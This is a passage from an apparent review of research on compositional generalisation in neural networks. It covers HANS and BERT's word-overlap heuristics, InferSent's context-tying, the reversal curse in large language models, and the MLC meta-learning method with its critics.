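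### Retraining InferSent

A heuristic can work on a dataset even if training on that dataset didn't cause the network to adopt it. InferSent's architecture might have been unable to represent the rules for comparisons, so that it would have needed a heuristic whatever the data. To check, Dasgupta and colleagues trained it on about 40,000 Comparisons pairs, 7% as many as in SNLI, and tested it on 2,000 others.

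| Training data | Accuracy on Comparisons | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 45.36% | 84.84% |
| SNLI first, then Comparisons | 99.8% | 56.37% |
| SNLI and Comparisons mixed from the start | 99.55% or 100.00% | 84.96% |

The two figures in the last row appear in the text and the table of the same paper, and the difference between them doesn't affect the conclusion.

Fine-tuning, which means further training of a trained network, taught InferSent the comparisons but lowered its SNLI score almost to the averaged-word baseline's 53.99%. Mixed training taught it the comparisons without lowering its SNLI score. The architecture could therefore represent the rules for comparisons, but training on SNLI alone had not required it to.

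This result is evidence of the architecture's capacity more than of how abstract the learned rules were, because the test pairs contained new combinations of X, Y and Z in the same sentence frames as the training pairs. In the study's further tests, which used new words and familiar words from other contexts, the rules carried over better in some cases than in others. Adding examples also cannot fully solve the problem, because the number of possible sentences is unlimited and the network must at some point generalise from the examples it has.

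### HANS: ordinary sentences and a stronger model

Comparisons covers one construction, and InferSent soon had stronger competitors. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested four networks on a wider range of sentences. They trained all four on MNLI, a dataset of 392,702 pairs that resembles SNLI but draws on many genres of speech and writing. Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three heuristics. The last two columns of the table show how many MNLI training pairs each heuristic gets right and wrong.

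| Heuristic | A premise entails... | Example where it fails | Right in MNLI | Wrong in MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

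Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence is also a case of lexical overlap, so the counts in the upper rows include those below. The overlap heuristic fails on 261 pairs, less than 0.07% of MNLI, so a network could get all of them wrong and hardly affect its training accuracy. Another shortcut could correctly classify 133 of these pairs, which have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care" and "I care").

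HANS has 30,000 pairs, generated from 30 templates. The heuristics give the right answer for the half that are entailments and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues chose the words so that every sentence would be plausible, because a network could otherwise reject "The book read the student" without using its structure. When an item depended on a verb that can take more than one construction, they used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each construction.

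BERT, a pretrained Transformer, was the strongest of the four networks and scored 84% on MNLI. It scored between 95% and 99% on the HANS pairs that are entailments, but on the others it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. Guessing would have given 50%. It scored 0% on simple swaps, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

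BERT probably had the information it needed to tell these sentences apart. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. They think the examples in MNLI did not show clearly that this distinction matters for inference. Architecture also made some difference. A network whose input included each sentence's grammatical structure scored 11% on the constituent pairs that are not entailments, while a recurrent network trained on the same data scored 1%.

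People also found HANS difficult, but they made different errors. 95 crowd workers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), whereas anyone relying on the three heuristics would have done much better on the entailments.

### What added examples changed

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to MNLI and retrained the networks. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS, with no loss on MNLI. The network that ignores word order still scored only 26% on the lexical-overlap pairs that are not entailments, because no amount of data can teach it a distinction that depends on word order.

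To check whether BERT had simply memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment while withholding some of them from training. When they withheld the subject-object swaps, BERT's accuracy on them still rose from 0% to 100%. When they withheld pairs in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", its accuracy on these fell from 100% to 0%. The training data still contained passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, and BERT had apparently learned from them to reject every pair with a passive premise, so the added data had replaced one heuristic with another.

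They also tested BERT on "same" items from Comparisons, a construction that HANS does not include. Here are its scores on the contradictions, where the overlap heuristic fails:

| BERT's training data | Short sentences | Long sentences |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 28% | 26% |
| MNLI and HANS-like examples | 73% | 33% |

BERT had therefore learned something more general than the HANS templates, but it improved less on long sentences. A rule over variables would work equally well whether X is "the dog" or "the dog with glasses in a white dress". McCoy and colleagues suspect that BERT improved less on long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

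The training data don't completely determine which strategy a network learns. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that models with similar scores on the ordinary test set vary widely in how they generalise to HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT models trained on MNLI averaged 9.5% on the lexical-overlap pairs that are not entailments, with a spread between runs as large as the average. When many strategies fit the training data almost equally well, chance differences between runs can affect which one the network learns.

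*UNMASK* also describes a method that, instead of adding examples, automatically identifies likely shortcuts and trains the network to rely on them less. This raised the average on those pairs to 54.3% and lowered MNLI accuracy by about one point, but results still varied widely between runs.

### Later models

InferSent and the original BERT are now historical systems, but researchers still use HANS to test for reliance on shortcuts, as in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026). The table below gives overall HANS scores for BERT and several larger models. The BERT and GPT-4o figures come from *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), which also cites the ChatGPT-3.5 figure. The others come from *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

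| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on MNLI | Not applicable | 52% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion weights | None | 51.6% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion weights | Several | 73.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | A few | 52.3% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | None | 75% |
| GPT-4o | None | 82% |

A model that scores near 50% can still be strongly biased towards one label. Min and colleagues' BERT models labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailments, so they were right on nearly all of the half that were entailments and wrong on nearly all of the half that were not.

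Size helps, but not enough unless training or prompting makes the task clear. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with up to 405 billion weights, before any training to follow instructions. All did poorly on HANS without examples in the prompt, improved sharply with even one, and gained little after about ten. Madaan and colleagues also trained two similar models and found almost no HANS text in their pretraining data, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. But the examples in the prompt came from HANS itself, and they may have shown the models that shared words do not guarantee entailment, as the added training data did for BERT.

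GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS without any examples. A model that always relied on the three heuristics would score 50%, so GPT-4o does not generally rely on them. It was still less accurate on HANS than on MNLI, where it scored 91%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably score higher.

A higher HANS score also doesn't always mean better inference. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o each sentence along with a diagram-like representation of its meaning, the model's accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The representations exaggerated small differences between sentences and made GPT-4o reject entailments more often. This helps on HANS, where such differences often matter, but hurts on MNLI, where they often don't.

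The closest later counterpart to Comparisons is in Japanese. In *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?*, Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025) tested GPT-4o and several versions of Llama on 4,304 problems generated from templates. The models often concluded from "Taro is heavier than Hanako" that Taro is heavy, which doesn't follow, since both might be light. Mikami and colleagues suggest word overlap as a possible cause.

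Another of their results shows that word overlap can't explain all of GPT-4o's errors. One Japanese form of the comparison, with "izyoo-ni", presupposes that Hanako is heavy too, so "Hanako is heavy" does follow. Its words overlap with the premise just as much, but GPT-4o got only 4.9% of these problems right, even after seeing a solved example of the same kind. English has no equivalent construction, so a lack of knowledge about Japanese seems a better explanation than overlap.

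Shared words still affect how language models represent sentences. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found this influence throughout the layers of the models they studied, including models trained specifically to judge similarity of meaning. Information about word overlap is therefore available to the models, but this does not establish that they rely on it when they judge an inference.

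New datasets can also contain the regularities that made the heuristics work. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces a set of inference problems about Southeast Asian cultures and tests how well word overlap alone predicts the labels. Word overlap scored 57% before filtering and 40% on the hardest filtered set, compared with about 33% for random guessing. In the filtered data, overlap is highest for entailments, lower for contradictions and lowest for neutral pairs. In SNLI, the pairs with the highest overlap were far more often neutral than contradictory, so training on each dataset would favour a different shortcut.

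## Why a familiar word can be harder to generalise than a new one

After retraining, InferSent could apply the comparison rules to new combinations of familiar nouns, each of which had appeared in every type of comparison during training. A rule over variables should also work for nouns that never appeared in training, and for nouns that appeared only in other kinds of sentence pair. Dasgupta and colleagues tested both cases and found that the network did fairly well with completely new nouns but much worse with some familiar ones.

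### New words and misplaced words

InferSent trained on SNLI and Comparisons together scored 82.0% when X and Z in "X is more Y than Z" were nouns that appeared nowhere in its training data. It scored 84.9% when they were long noun phrases such as "the grumpy man in front of us", although the comparisons in training had used only short ones like "the man". When a random list of 300 numbers replaced each noun, it scored 83.2%. InferSent trained only on SNLI scored about 48% on each of the new-noun and random-list tests.

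The list of numbers for a real noun resembles the lists for other nouns, so a network could handle a new noun by treating it like a similar old one. A list of random numbers doesn't resemble any noun, yet accuracy was just as high, so the network seems to have applied the rule largely by position in the sentence. It still got about one pair in six wrong, although its scores with familiar nouns were almost perfect, and Dasgupta and colleagues call its representation only "partially abstract".

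When adjectives from SNLI filled the noun positions, accuracy fell to 49.3%. The network had seen these words before, but never in those positions. Dasgupta and colleagues consider this failure roughly human, because people also apply rules only to words of the right category. They see no clear right answer to whether "The punctual is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "The punctual is not more cheerful than the man". This seems doubtful, because many readers would call the pair a contradiction without knowing what "the punctual" is, just as they would with a made-up noun. Dasgupta and colleagues did not ask people. Having a second adjective in the sentence may also have made it harder for the network to identify the quality being compared.

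### The biased-exposure experiment

Misplaced adjectives break the rules of grammar, but words also occur unevenly within those rules. People write that broccoli is more nutritious than candy far more often than they write the reverse. To study the effect of uneven experience, Dasgupta and colleagues created some artificially:

1. They generated 920 long noun phrases and divided them at random into 460 background phrases and 460 target phrases.
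2. They used two contexts, the "same" pairs and the more-less pairs from Comparisons.
3. For each combination of phrase set and context, they made 5,000 training pairs and 5,000 test pairs.
4. They fine-tuned three copies of InferSent, each on 10,000 pairs, with half from each context.

The control network trained only on background phrases, in both contexts. For the other two networks, target phrases replaced half of the background phrases in one context. One network trained on target phrases only in more-less pairs, and the other only in "same" pairs.

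| Test pairs | Control: no target phrases in training | Target phrases only in more-less pairs | Target phrases only in "same" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background phrases, both contexts | 97.44% | 97.02% | 98.0% |
| Target phrases, more-less pairs | 95.72% | 99.7% | 61.16% |
| Target phrases, "same" pairs | 95.78% | 67.71% | 99.96% |

All three networks had learned both rules, since they applied them to background phrases (top row). The control network had never met the target phrases in any context, yet it scored nearly 96% in both. The scores of 61.16% and 67.71% therefore can't be explained just by the phrases being new to the context in which they were tested. Meeting the phrases in one context raised the error rate in the other from about 4% to between 32% and 39%. Dasgupta and colleagues call this failure context-tying.

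The design of the data suggests how context-tying could arise. Swapping X and Z produces a contradiction in a "same" pair but an entailment in a more-less pair. If the target phrases appear only in more-less pairs, the network can learn to treat them as a sign that a swap means entailment. This shortcut always works in training, but it gives the wrong answer to every "same" pair. A network that relied on it completely would score 0% on those pairs, so a score of 67.71% would mean that the network relied on it only partly. The experiment doesn't establish that the network learned this shortcut. If it did, context-tying is another surface heuristic that works on the training data, like the word-overlap heuristic.

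### How close this is to belief bias

Dasgupta and colleagues describe the result as "something akin to belief bias". In both cases, the learner can apply a rule in general, but its earlier experience with particular content affects whether it applies the rule to that content. "Candy is more nutritious than broccoli" entails "broccoli is less nutritious than candy", but someone who has only heard the opposite may hesitate to draw that conclusion.

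However, that person hesitates because they think the statements are false. The network had no grounds for such a belief, because the researchers assigned the phrases at random and no comparison was truer than its reverse. It had learned which type of inference went with which phrases. To imitate belief bias more closely, researchers could train a network on pairs in which broccoli is nearly always more nutritious, and then test it on premises that state the opposite.

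People can also overcome belief bias when they have time to think. InferSent produces every answer in a single pass of fixed length, so it has no slower method to use. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Their result is perhaps best treated as a hypothesis that uneven experience is one source of belief bias, and it is weak evidence that people and networks share that bias.

### Would the cure need too many examples?

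Most words occur in only a small fraction of the contexts that grammar allows. Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that a network without built-in structure would probably need "combinatorially large" amounts of added data to learn fully systematic representations, since every word would have to appear in every context.

Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, give some reason for optimism. They worked on SCAN's "jump" split, where "jump" appears in training only on its own and the original training set has just three other verbs. They added invented commands such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same grammar, but no new examples of "jump", and they removed some original examples so that the training set did not grow. As the number of verbs rose, both Transformers and LSTMs became nearly perfectly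 accurate. With enough verbs, a Transformer did well after training on only about 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original number.

The networks' representation of "jump" also moved closer to those of the other verbs, which may be why they treated it the same way. The method worked for several isolated verbs at once. With 100 ordinary verbs in training and ten that appeared only on their own, the best Transformer scored 94.5% on longer commands containing those ten.

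But the added verbs had to appear in enough different commands. The networks struggled when a tenth of the verbs had 500 longer commands each and most of the others had only one. Ordinary language also has a few very common words and many rare ones, so this limits the method.

In another experiment, Patel and colleagues trained a Transformer first on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, and then on the original SCAN data. When this further training could change all the weights, the network generalised very poorly to "jump". When it could change only the representations of individual words and the output layer, the network generalised almost perfectly. The later data evidently overwrote the general rules for verbs when the weights that stored them were free to change, but did not remove the ability to learn such rules.

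These results are evidence that a network doesn't need to train on every word in every context, which Dasgupta and colleagues' control network had already shown. That network trained on 460 background phrases in both contexts and applied the rules to phrases that weren't in its training data. The networks with biased exposure trained on the same background phrases, also in both contexts, but this didn't prevent context-tying. The "jump" case is closer to the control condition, because a network that has seen a word once, on its own, has little to unlearn.

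SCAN's "around right" split is a closer match. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) describes it as a test of two modifiers that each occur in training commands but never together. According to *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), recurrent networks fail on this split too. The pessimistic claim therefore looks too strong for new and rare words. It remains open for words that occur often in training, but only in certain contexts. Settling it would require repeating the biased-exposure experiment with a much smaller share of target phrases, or with a few training examples of them in the missing context.

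### Facts learned in one direction

A related failure occurs in much larger models. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for some people and always after it for others. They then asked questions in both directions, using wordings not seen in training. The table shows the accuracy of the largest version, with 175 billion weights.

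| Order in training | Question in the same direction | Question in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on names followed by descriptions, the model was given a description and assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, nor did adding other facts stated in both orders, and larger models did no better.

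Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though they asked each question ten times and counted it as correct if one answer was right. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 trained on, a slightly different prompt might have raised the score, and training may have taught the model to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without that training showed the same gap.

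The models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, but not when they have only learned it in training. As in context-tying, they have the rule and the item but fail to apply the rule to the item. People also find it harder to recall a sequence backwards, though Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect this extreme.

### Why reversal fails

Part of the explanation is what the model has to predict. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, a model trained to predict the next word learns from the sentence "A is B" to produce B after A, but not A after B. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the problem persists even with trillions of words of training text, because many facts are rare, and that also training on reversed text, with names kept intact,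 improves performance on reversal.

Researchers disagree about whether there is a deeper cause. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the Transformer architecture can learn reversal. They gave each person and relation its own single symbol instead of a name made of several word fragments. They trained Transformers on one set of facts in both directions and on another set in only one direction, then tested the missing direction. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranked first.

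Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse to how models build representations from names. In their view, a model represents a person differently when reading the name as the subject of a sentence and when predicting it as the object, so it fails to connect what it learns in the two roles. They also think that the representations of people with similar names interfere with each other during learning, because updating one partly changes the other. If they are right about the two roles, the reversal curse is quite close to context-tying, with grammatical roles as the contexts.

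*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained with methods that had apparently solved the problem. One method hides words in a sentence and has the model fill them in using the words on both sides. Another shows the model a copy of the sentence with words hidden, then has it predict the full sentence. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrity data, reversal scores were 86.4% and 45.0% respectively, compared with close to 0% for ordinary next-word training. On comparisons with nonsense nouns, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the two methods scored 60.2% and 16.7%.

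When Coda-Forno and colleagues stopped hiding A in training, so that the models never had to work it out from B, reversal accuracy fell to 0%. In the successful models, the representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish a fact and its reverse from certain other pairs of facts. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately, though their test could have missed a more complicated connection. On this account, the training methods give the model practice in the missing direction but not a general way to reverse what it knows. That is a milder version of the problem that Dasgupta and colleagues feared, because training has to cover only two directions for each fact.

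### Learning from the prompt and from fine-tuning

Berglund and colleagues noted only in passing that models can reverse a fact given in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) systematically compared fine-tuning with prompting in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then measured the probability the model gave each of several possible answers.

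On the celebrity facts, the model was nearly perfect with the documents in the prompt and close to 0% after fine-tuning. It had scored near chance (25%, with four names to choose from) beforehand, so fine-tuning made it worse. It consistently chose names that had followed descriptions in training over names that had only come before them, whatever the question. This is the closest parallel in a large model to the biased-exposure result, and again the effect is visible only by comparison with an untrained control.

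The prompt's advantage was smaller on the nonsense comparisons, possibly because unfamiliar words make a long prompt harder to use. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, performance from the prompt also dropped. Fine-tuned models also reversed some facts, at above-chance rates, when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Learning that eagles have wings gives a model some indirect support for "eagles are a type of bird", even if the relation appears in its training data only as "birds include eagles".

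Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, place the reversal curse in a wider class of failures, in which a model learns what its current task requires but little of what might be useful for a different one. They contrast this with experiments from the 1920s onwards in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, and later went straight to the food or water when they needed it. They propose retrieving the original document and putting it back in the prompt, where the model can use it flexibly. This improved performance on many of their tests, but the researchers used an oracle retrieval system, one guaranteed to find relevant documents. A practical system would have to find "Plato taught Aristotle" when someone asks who taught Aristotle.

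## Training that helps networks recombine what they know

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) introduced meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), a training method that forces a network to rely on its prompt, the source of information that models tend to use more flexibly. MLC is the best-known attempt to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn with a standard network.

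### A new language in every episode

MLC divides training into episodes. For each episode, a program generates a small random grammar with seven words. Four words each stand for a coloured circle, and the other three are function words, which repeat or rearrange the colours of neighbouring words. The network gets 14 study examples, which pair instructions with sequences of colours, and has to answer ten queries, which are new instructions in the same language. It receives each query together with the study examples as a single input, but never receives the grammar.

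Here is how this works with the grammar that Lake and Baroni reserved for testing. Suppose the study examples include these:

- dax → RED
- wif → GREEN
- lug → BLUE
- zup → YELLOW
- dax fep → RED RED RED
- wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN
- dax kiki lug → BLUE RED
- wif blicket dax kiki lug → BLUE GREEN RED GREEN

"Fep" repeats the colour before it three times. "Blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second. "Kiki" swaps whatever comes before it with whatever comes after it, and the last example shows that it does this after "blicket" has applied. The query "zup blicket lug kiki wif fep" then works out as follows:

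1. "Zup blicket lug" gives YELLOW BLUE YELLOW.
2. "Wif fep" gives GREEN GREEN GREEN.
3. "Kiki" puts the second result first, so the answer is GREEN GREEN GREEN YELLOW BLUE YELLOW.

The study examples contain "zup" only on its own, just as the training data in SCAN's "jump" split contain "jump" only on its own. The answer is also longer than any answer in the study examples.

In the next episode "zup" might mean red, or it might be a function word, so memorising its meaning doesn't help. The network does better by learning to work out meanings from the study examples. Lake and Baroni also trained the same kind of network on all the episodes without showing it the study examples with each query. Even after further training on the 14 study examples from the test language, this network answered none of the test queries correctly.

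The MLC network is a small Transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes and then froze its weights, so anything it learned about the test language had to come from the study examples. The test grammar was new, but its words, colours and general types of rule had appeared in training.

### How people do on the same task

Fodor and Pylyshyn based their claims about people on thought experiments. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, measured what people can do by teaching the test language to 30 participants recruited online. The participants saw two examples of each function word and then answered new queries, with the examples still on the screen so they didn't need to memorise them. Each participant had a different random assignment of words to meanings.

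Accuracy was 88.0% for "fep", 83.3% for "blicket" and 86.4% for "kiki". It was 76.0% on queries that combined function words, and 72.5% on the longest ones, which were the same length as the query above. These figures exclude people who failed attention checks or did not learn the study examples. With everyone included, average accuracy on the single-function stages was 72.0%.

Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never scored above 2.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the networks started from random weights, whereas the participants had a lifetime of experience with language.

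The participants' mistakes followed patterns. In 24.4% of errors, they translated each word into exactly one colour, as if "fep" were the name of a colour too. In 23.3% of errors on instructions with "kiki", they kept the colours in the order of the words instead of swapping them.

A second experiment tested a third tendency, to give new words new meanings. When "dax" meant red and the only available colours were red and blue, 18 of 22 participants answered "zup" with a single blue circle. The tendency was weaker when the examples contradicted it or when more unused colours were available.

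In a third experiment, 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without any examples. Seventeen gave answers that fitted all three tendencies perfectly. These tendencies can mislead people about function words, but they probably also explain how people learn so much from two examples. Someone who treated each instruction as an indivisible whole would have no basis for interpreting a new one.

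### What the match with human errors shows

The 2023 paper uses the same human data, so it is not an independent replication of the earlier finding. Across all ten queries, 80.7% of the participants' answers were correct. Lake and Baroni trained their main network to reflect this, using the correct answer as the target for 80% of training queries. For the other 20%, the target contained a human-like mistake, made either by translating word by word or by applying a rule with its arguments possibly swapped.

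The table compares people with samples of the network's answers, using the most systematic of ten training runs.

| | People | MLC network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer is longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that translate word by word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| "Kiki" errors that keep the input order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

When the network gave only its most probable answer to each query, it got all ten right.

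Lake and Baroni trained the network to reproduce people's overall accuracy and both types of error, so the similar accuracy is unsurprising. The result shows that a standard Transformer can learn to apply a rule while making human-like mistakes, but not that the mistakes arise naturally from learning to combine words, or that people make them for the same reason. The correlation of 0.79 between the network's accuracy and people's accuracy across the ten queries is somewhat better evidence, because Lake and Baroni did not train the network to do worse on particular queries.

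They also used log-likelihood to compare how well different models predicted people's answers (closer to zero is better). MLC scored −358.1. A hand-built symbolic model that used the correct grammar and made the same kinds of mistakes as people scored −357.2, so we can't tell from these data which of the two better explains human reasoning. An MLC network trained only on correct answers scored −496.9.

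MLC did predict people's answers better than a symbolic model with the three tendencies built in on the task without examples. Lake and Baroni trained MLC on the answers of most participants and had it predict the others' answers. It scored −693.1, compared with −1,008.5 for the symbolic model. The network had evidently learned some human patterns that the researchers had not specified. But in a further experiment, it failed to reproduce finer details of human biases that had not been part of its training.

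### Results on SCAN and COGS

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni trained MLC only on correct answers and created episodes by shuffling the meanings of words. In a SCAN episode, "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right" might exchange meanings, while words such as "twice" and "around" kept theirs. The network again had to work out the current meanings from a few examples. At test time, the words had their original meanings.

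| Test | Same Transformer without meta-learning | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 93.9% | 99.1% |

The "around right" result suggests that a network can avoid context-tying without training on correct uses of the missing combination, if something in training breaks the link between a word and its usual contexts. Shuffling can turn "walk around left" into "walk around right", so the withheld phrase does appear in training, but its meaning varies between episodes. "Jump" likewise appears in longer commands.

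But Lake and Baroni chose which words to shuffle, and this showed the network which words were interchangeable. For COGS, they shuffled words within classes, such as 406 common nouns and 103 proper nouns. They argue that a learner could discover such broad classes from the contexts in which words appear. This is plausible, but MLC did not have to discover the classes itself.

Shuffling words does not create new sentence structures or longer answers, and MLC scored 0% on SCAN's length split and on all three structural cases in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its query is unlike its study examples. They do not expect it to work for new kinds of episodes.

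### Criticism of MLC

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested whether MLC is systematic even within the kind of episode it trained on. They used the version trained only on correct answers, so its mistakes can't be imitations of human ones. They kept Lake and Baroni's study examples, generated 100 new queries at random, and tested each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

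One of the failures is close to a query that Lake and Baroni used. The network could handle "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but when "dax" replaced the first "zup", it was right for only 46% of the assignments. Accepting answers that would be correct if the words were grouped differently would raise its score to 70%. Accuracy also depended on the choice of colour, which should be irrelevant. It was 62% when the word that appeared only on its own meant green, but 16% when it meant yellow.

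Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas by email that the order of the study examples might be responsible. Shuffling them raised accuracy from 46% to 64%, and accuracy for yellow from 16% to 41%. Goodale and Mascarenhas regard this sensitivity to order as another failure of systematicity. Their view seems fair, since the network had trained on study examples in random order.

They then changed the rule for "fep" so that it repeated a colour a different number of times. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, with accuracy falling as the number rose, but not nine times or just once. Nine colours is longer than any answer in training, so that failure resembles the one on SCAN's length split. The failure to repeat a colour just once is harder to explain this way.

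Goodale and Mascarenhas report the most damaging result. They trained their own network without any rules that produce four colours, and it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though its training had included both shorter and longer repetitions. They expect people would have no trouble with this but did not test any people.

Lake and Baroni had already acknowledged that MLC is limited to episodes like those in training, so the failure at nine is consistent with their account. The failures on a quarter of the new queries are a bigger problem for them, because those queries used the test grammar and the original study examples. Ten queries were too few to establish that the network had learned the rules, even though it answered them all correctly.

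A single successful network would not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, but as *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* points out, a training method that reliably produced such networks would be evidence against their main criticism. Given the failures above, MLC does not yet seem reliable enough to provide that evidence.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* independently supports the more modest claim that a network can learn to combine rules it has only just read. It describes another meta-trained network that gave good answers on combinations of colours and animals missing from its study examples. Like people, the network did better when examples of the same kind were grouped together than when they were mixed.

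### Covering more combinations

MLC's random grammars expose a network to many different rules and combinations. Ordinary training might have a similar effect if the data were varied enough. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied standard networks on families of tasks built from shared parts. They found that increasing the data and the size of the network was enough for the networks to generalise to new combinations. This worked for several ways of presenting the tasks to the network, provided that the training tasks covered enough of the possible combinations.

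When the networks succeeded, a simple linear calculation on their internal activity could recover the parts of the current task. Redhardt and colleagues also found that a measure based on this calculation correlated with image generators' failures to combine familiar concepts. How a model represents the parts may therefore help predict where it will fail, although the correlation does not show that the representation causes the failure.

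*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* found that diversity mattered more than quantity in training vision models. Its experiments varied the amount of data, the variety of concepts and the share of combinations covered. Despite the apparent disagreement about scale, this result is compatible with that of Redhardt and colleagues, which also depends on sufficient coverage. More data helps much more if it adds new combinations than if it repeats old ones. Similarly, Patel and colleagues found that adding verbs to SCAN helped even though the training set did not grow.

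Broad training data doesn't guarantee success on a particular task. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that GPT-4, despite its enormous and varied training data, scored only 58% on the MLC task in Lake and Baroni's own tests. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

### Rewarding the whole answer

Another approach uses reinforcement learning, which can reward an answer as a whole, whereas imitation learning gives feedback on each word or symbol of the target answer in turn. Fu and Liu compared two rewards. The first was 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 for anything else. The second gave partial credit for including the right elements and for arranging them in the right pattern. For JUMP JUMP LTURN, the elements are JUMP and LTURN, and the pattern is one element twice followed by a different one.

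The two rewards worked about equally well, so the model did not need feedback on which part of its answer was wrong. It did have to learn by imitation first, because reinforcement learning was unstable without this stage.

The gains over imitation were at most about 6 percentage points, except on SCAN's length split. On that split, the gain was concentrated just beyond the training limit of 22 actions. It was largest for answers of 24 to 26 actions, and accuracy fell for longer ones. The best Llama model produced 98% of the required elements and matched 92% of the positions in the correct pattern, but only 23% of its answers were entirely right.

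Reinforcement learning also seems to have added few new abilities on CFQ. On CFQ's third MCD split, the Llama model trained only by imitation answered 77.9% of questions correctly on a single attempt and 83.3% within ten attempts. Reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy to 83.4%, but accuracy within ten attempts rose only to 83.6%.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a model takes some useful step in a fraction p of its attempts. Let Δ be the difference between its success rate with the step and without it, and let s be its overall success rate. Among successful attempts, the share that contain the step is higher than p by

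p(1 − p)Δ / s

For example, if the model takes the step in 10% of attempts, and succeeds 60% of the time with it and 20% without it, its overall success rate is 24%. The increase is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.24 = 0.15, so the step appears in 25% of the successful attempts. Training on those successes makes the step more common. But if the model never takes the step, p is 0 and this training can't reinforce it.

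### Practising parts and practising combinations

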